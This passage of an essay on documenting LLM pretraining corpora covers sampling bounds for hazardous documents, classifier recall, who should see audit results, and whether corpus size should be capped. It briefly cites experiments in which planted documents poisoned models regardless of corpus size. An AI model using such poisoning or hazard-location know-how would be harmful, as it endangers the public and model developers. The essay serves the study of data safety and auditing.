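| Prevalence, with 95% interval | 0 to 3 per million if the classifier misses nothing, or 0 to 3.7 per million at the measured recall |
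| Measured recall | 80% (interval 74–85%), on 200 relevant documents from journals, forums and old reports |
| Date and version | March 2026, version 1.2 |
| Who checked | Two chemists, one of them from outside the company |

The second field is there because readers tend to assume a search covered more than it did. The date matters because the makers may later change the corpus, and specialists may learn of hazards that nobody had thought to search for.

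If a random sample of a million documents contains no hazardous ones, a corpus of 10 billion could still contain up to about 30,000, using the upper end of the 95% interval. If a fraction *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper end of the interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a sample of a million, that is about 3 hazardous documents per million.

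That bound assumes the classifier would have caught every hazardous document in the sample. With a recall of *r*, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *r*). At 80% recall it is about 3.7 per million, or roughly 37,000 documents. Human reviewers could not replace the classifier, because one person would need about 49,000 hours to read a million pages of 700 words each.

A larger random sample would help, but even with a perfect classifier, the developer would need to sample 60 million documents to rule out more than 500 in the corpus. If the documents have topic labels, the developer could instead draw the whole sample from those labeled scientific. If a billion documents had that label, the bound for them would be 3,000, but the sample would give no information about documents with other labels.

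It would be better to run the classifier on the whole corpus, as Olmo 3's developers did with their topic and quality classifiers. Suppose there are 500 hazardous documents, and the classifier has 80% recall and wrongly flags one harmless document in 10,000. It would flag about a million documents, of which 400 would be hazardous. If the chemists read a random 10,000 of these, they would expect to find about four hazardous ones. After allowing for recall, finding four would suggest that the whole corpus has between about 140 and 1,300 hazardous documents, which is far more useful than an upper limit of 37,000.

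The estimate would still depend heavily on the measured recall. If the 200 test documents were mostly journal papers, as in O'Brien and colleagues' test, the true number could lie well outside the interval.

### Who should see the results?

Publishing the locations of hazardous text could help people who are looking for it. Appel raises a similar objection to the security questions, because attackers can read documentation too. The strength of the objection depends on how much detail the developer publishes. An attacker gains very little from reading that a corpus has between 140 and 1,300 documents about toxic chemicals. A list of those documents would be much more dangerous, because chemists would already have separated them from the harmless ones, and some might no longer be on the public web.

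With an open corpus, anyone who has the classifier can produce such a list. A developer could publish the classifier's recall and keep the classifier private, but then outsiders could not check the results. Releasing a corpus before and after a hazard filter would also reveal the list, because anyone could compare the two versions. If the developer released only the filtered version, outsiders could still compare it with Common Crawl's archive, but if the hazard filter ran alongside ordinary quality filters, its removals would be mixed in with billions of others.

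*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models reveal dangerous biomedical information, divides its material in a similar way. The team plans to publish the categories, scoring rules, code and overall results, with placeholders for sensitive details, and to restrict access to other material. A corpus developer could likewise publish the hazard section and give only approved researchers the search terms, the flagged documents and examples of what the classifier missed.

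Another option is to give the full results only to a regulator or an independent auditor. For a private corpus, the auditor could search the text on the company's computers and publish the totals. This would avoid much of the companies' objection about trade secrets, and the public would learn more than it can from any current summary of a leading model. It would need new rules or a voluntary agreement, because the European AI Office does not check whether a developer trained on specific content.

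Confidential checks can also miss problems that the auditor doesn't think to look for. Thiel's group could look for child abuse images in LAION-5B because the list of links was public. An auditor with sole access might have checked only the categories in the datasheet, which did not mention such images. A company that keeps its corpus private could reduce this risk by letting outside researchers propose searches for the auditor to run.

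## Should a corpus be no larger than its makers can document?

Auditors and outside researchers can examine a corpus only after it has been collected. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that developers should budget for documentation before collecting a dataset, and collect only as much text as they can document thoroughly within that budget.

### Documentation debt

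"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is about the risks of ever larger language models, which Bender and colleagues compare to parrots because they string words together without reference to meaning. It focuses mainly on bias. Web text overrepresents some people, and collecting more of it does not correct this. For example, OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filters narrow the selection further. GPT-3's filter reportedly did well at removing unintelligible pages, but nobody had measured what else it removed.

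Developers who do not know what is in their data cannot correct for any of this. Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", where datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The term comes from "technical debt" in software engineering, where hurried work takes more work to fix later. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) applies the same idea to data and recommends setting aside money to repay the debt.

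Some missing documentation can be written later. Bandy and Vincent describe their BookCorpus datasheet as a start, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) provides short "data briefs" for more than 200 datasets that researchers had used to study fairness. The study of C4 shows that late documentation is also possible for a corpus over a hundred times larger than BookCorpus, though it rarely recovers the makers' reasons for their choices, whatever the corpus's size.

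Documentation debt also passes to later datasets. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) point out in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that people reuse and build on pretraining datasets, which makes the datasets seem legitimate. SlimPajama, for instance, has no page addresses, so anyone who builds on it starts without them.

### The comparison with archives

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, examined how archivists handle large collections of human records. They call web crawling "laissez-faire" collection because the collectors exercise little judgement about individual items, and they call archives that select their material "interventionist". At the Hoover Archives in California, committees write a mission statement and a collecting policy. Professional staff then decide whether to take each group of papers, and may discard individual items to protect privacy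 or because they are irrelevant. Archivists record these decisions as well as the contents of the collection.

Jo and Gebru tried the approach on WebText, the 8 million documents used to train GPT-2. In a draft mission statement for it, they wrote that its makers had done little to select the pages beyond requiring three net upvotes on Reddit and leaving out Wikipedia. They also drafted a mission statement for a companion dataset, for which staff would use interviews and community archives to collect English from Americans who seldom write online.

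The WebText statement would take an afternoon to write and would suit a corpus of any size. The companion dataset would have to be small because people would collect it by hand. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that full-time staff are expensive, that scaling these methods to machine-learning datasets needs further study, and that careful selection gives power to those who select.

If curators spent one minute on each document, WebText would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for 74 people. The Olmo 3 mix, which has 3.87 billion documents, would be a year's work for about 36,000 people.

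Even archives do not describe every item. According to the blog post *Provenance Without Context*, the US National Archives describes a large collection of microfilmed Nazi Party records by series and roll. The individual membership cards have essentially no descriptions, not even the members' names. Searching that catalogue for one member is much the same problem as searching a table of data sources for one poisoned document.

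### Is the problem size or selection?

*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) makes a broader case for curation, which it defines as making choices about what a dataset includes. By that definition every developer curates, because taking whatever a crawler returns is also a choice. A reviewer had objected that modern training sets are so large that they are "the entire data universe" and not a sample. Rogers replied that this would be true only if they contained everything people say and write. Much speech is private or on closed platforms, and access to technology is unequal, so even an enormous corpus is a sample of some people's language.

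Rogers wants developers to document their choices but does not propose a maximum size. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argues against one. He endorses most of Bender and colleagues' paper, but thinks it shows only that size is not enough to make data good, not that a dataset can be too big. He argues that a small model trained on bad data can be just as racist or hard to interpret, and that the difficulty of collecting good data in large amounts is a challenge rather than a reason to stop.

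I think Goldberg is right about bias but overlooks documentation debt, the paper's one argument against size itself. A corpus can be too big for its makers to know what is in it, even if most of it is excellent.

He also objects that people disagree about what kind of language a model should learn. For example, a model that had never seen a slur could not recognise abusive text. Rogers accepts that researchers may want an unaltered record of how people write, as long as they say whose writing it is. The objection matters less for hazardous text, since few people would argue that a corpus needs a recipe for nerve gas to represent ordinary usage.

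### What the rule assumes

The rule makes sense only if three things are true:

- At some size, makers can document a corpus well enough to reveal the problems that matter.
- A corpus of that size is still large enough to train a model that does its job.
- Text that nobody has documented does more harm than good.

People who reject the rule usually argue that a smaller corpus would not be enough. Bender and colleagues themselves accept that Transformers, the type of model behind today's systems, have kept improving with more parameters and data. The datasets in their list of models grow from 16 gigabytes for BERT in 2019 to 745 gigabytes for Google's Switch-C in 2021. Corpora have kept growing since, and Beam's 13.7 trillion unique tokens are nearly 90 times C4's 156 billion.

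Developers who care about sources also want large corpora. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile partly because earlier openly licensed collections were too small or too low in quality to train capable models, and the makers of ROOTS supplemented their chosen sources with a web crawl.

There is also evidence that choosing text well can partly make up for having less of it. Google used BERT, which was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, in its search engine. Wettig and colleagues' mixes improved small models without adding tokens, and models trained on FineWeb-Edu do better on educational tests than models trained on the much larger FineWeb. But FineWeb-Edu is still far too large for people to check, and Hugging Face chose its pages with the help of a Llama 3 model whose training data Meta has not published. A corpus that looks small and carefully chosen may therefore depend on a large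 one that outsiders cannot examine.

These results do not show that a small corpus could produce a leading model in 2026. Wettig and colleagues worked with much smaller models, and Kandpal and colleagues compared their largest model with Llama models of the same size from 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish exact token counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot work out how much ability each extra trillion tokens adds.

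Whether a corpus is large enough also depends on what the model is for. Bender and colleagues note that larger language models had helped improve automatic captions for deaf people, but argue that the largest models were too slow for live captioning and that researchers were finding other ways to improve captions. That answer is reasonable here, but it is harder to give for an assistant that people expect to answer questions on any subject.

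### Can software do the documenting?

Developers can reply that nobody needs to read a corpus, because software can describe it, as in *What's In My Big Data?* and *Olmo 3*.

Bender and colleagues raised two objections to automated checks of a model's output, and both apply to checks of a corpus. The tools make mistakes, such as giving higher toxicity scores to sentences that mention marginalised groups, and they cover only the categories that somebody chose beforehand.

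Software is still much better than nothing, and it works well on large corpora. A random sample of a given size estimates how common something is about equally well whether the corpus has ten million documents or ten billion.

The number of documents that could have gone unnoticed does depend on the size of the corpus. If a sample of a million documents contains none on a subject, up to about 30 could remain in the smaller corpus and 30,000 in the larger one. Several experiments suggest that what a model learns about a rare subject depends on the number of documents about it. If so, this is the best argument for linking a corpus's size to its documentation budget. Bender and colleagues did not make this argument, because they were writing about bias, which usually comes from common text. Their one example of "dangerous knowledge" is advice on avoiding tax.

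### Small datasets that nobody documented

BookCorpus was small enough for a few people to catalogue, but it had no datasheet for years. Most of the poorly documented datasets that Rondina and colleagues audited were also much smaller than a web corpus. The researchers acknowledge that popular datasets tend to be old and may date from a time when fewer people cared about documentation. But the datasets were still in use, and nobody had gone back to improve their pages.

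Size is therefore not the only cause, and probably not the main one for most datasets. Rogers points to incentives, citing a reviewer who complained that a conference paper was "mostly a description of the corpus" and had little scientific contribution. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) advises developers to start documenting while they collect the data, but describes adoption of documentation standards as uneven.

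This strengthens the case for a documentation budget more than for a size limit. A team that set aside money and staff for documentation would have produced a good datasheet for BookCorpus, but a size limit without that budget might not have changed the corpus at all.

### What "documented" would have to mean

Bender and colleagues do not define "thoroughly documented", and the size of the largest permitted corpus depends on the definition. The table applies four possible definitions to the example of 500 documents about an unusual poison.

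| Definition | Largest corpus | What readers would learn about the 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| The makers record their sources, filters and reasons | No limit | Almost nothing |
| A classifier checks every document for chosen hazards, and people review a sample of what it flags | Limited only by computing costs | A rough count, if the makers chose toxic chemicals |
| A random sample of a million documents can rule out more than 500 on a subject | About 167 million documents | Whether there are more than 500 |
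| A person looks at every document for a minute | About 11 million documents, with 100 people working for a year | Which documents they are, if the person recognises the hazard |

The third limit rearranges the earlier sampling formula. For a sample of *n* documents with none on a subject to rule out more than *m* in the whole corpus, the corpus size *N* has to satisfy

*N* ≤ *m* × *n* / 3.

With *m* = 500 and *n* = 1 million, *N* is about 167 million, or one twenty-third of the Olmo 3 mix. This assumes the makers can recognise every relevant document in the sample.

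The fourth limit would allow little more than WebText. Human checking would not make such a corpus safe. Rogers cites an experiment in which GPT-2, trained on WebText, reproduced people's contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. A curator with a minute per page might well have approved those pages, because a telephone number on a public website looks harmless.

A source can also be fully described and still contain hazardous text. Suppose a curator collects declassified government reports and records the title, date, agency and licence of each one. Those records would satisfy almost any datasheet, even if the collection included an old report on a poison. The report's title might reveal the hazard, but only to a reader who already knew the poison's name.

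Documentation of a whole collection can hide problems in one part. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined XTREMESPEECH, a collection from four countries whose data statement it describes as a strong example of good practice. The reliability score for the Kenyan part was 0.13, little better than chance. The data statement gave one set of answers to the standard questions for all four countries, so readers could not have known that the Kenyan part was less reliable than the documentation suggested.

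Developers could apply a limit to only the riskiest sources instead of the whole corpus. Olmo 3's 83.8 million scientific PDFs are few enough to check by sampling. If a sample of a million contained none on a particular subject, the developers could rule out there being more than about 250 in the full set. They would still know little about rare subjects on ordinary web pages, including the retired chemist's.

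### What each side would have to prove

Supporters of the rule have the harder case to make about usefulness, since they accept that models improve with more data. They would have to show that a corpus small enough to document can train a model good enough for a stated purpose. This seems achievable for search or captions, but nobody has shown it for general assistants with a corpus that people could check by hand.

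They would also have to show that documentation prevents harm. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* says the benefits of documentation need more empirical study, and Boyd's experiment showed only that engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems sooner.

Developers who collect trillions of tokens would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. Rogers suggests estimating both, including the risk that terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse a model, but admits that it is unclear how to start. Bender and colleagues point out a further difficulty, that the people who benefit are often not the ones who are harmed. Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted documents also show that developers can't assume a larger corpus will dilute its harmful text.

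Developers who rely on automated description would have to show that it detects hazards nobody named in advance. Outsiders could test this by adding a few hundred harmless documents about an invented chemical to a corpus, then asking the developers to describe the corpus without telling them what to look for. If the description did not mention the chemical, the method would probably also miss a real one that was equally rare in the corpus.
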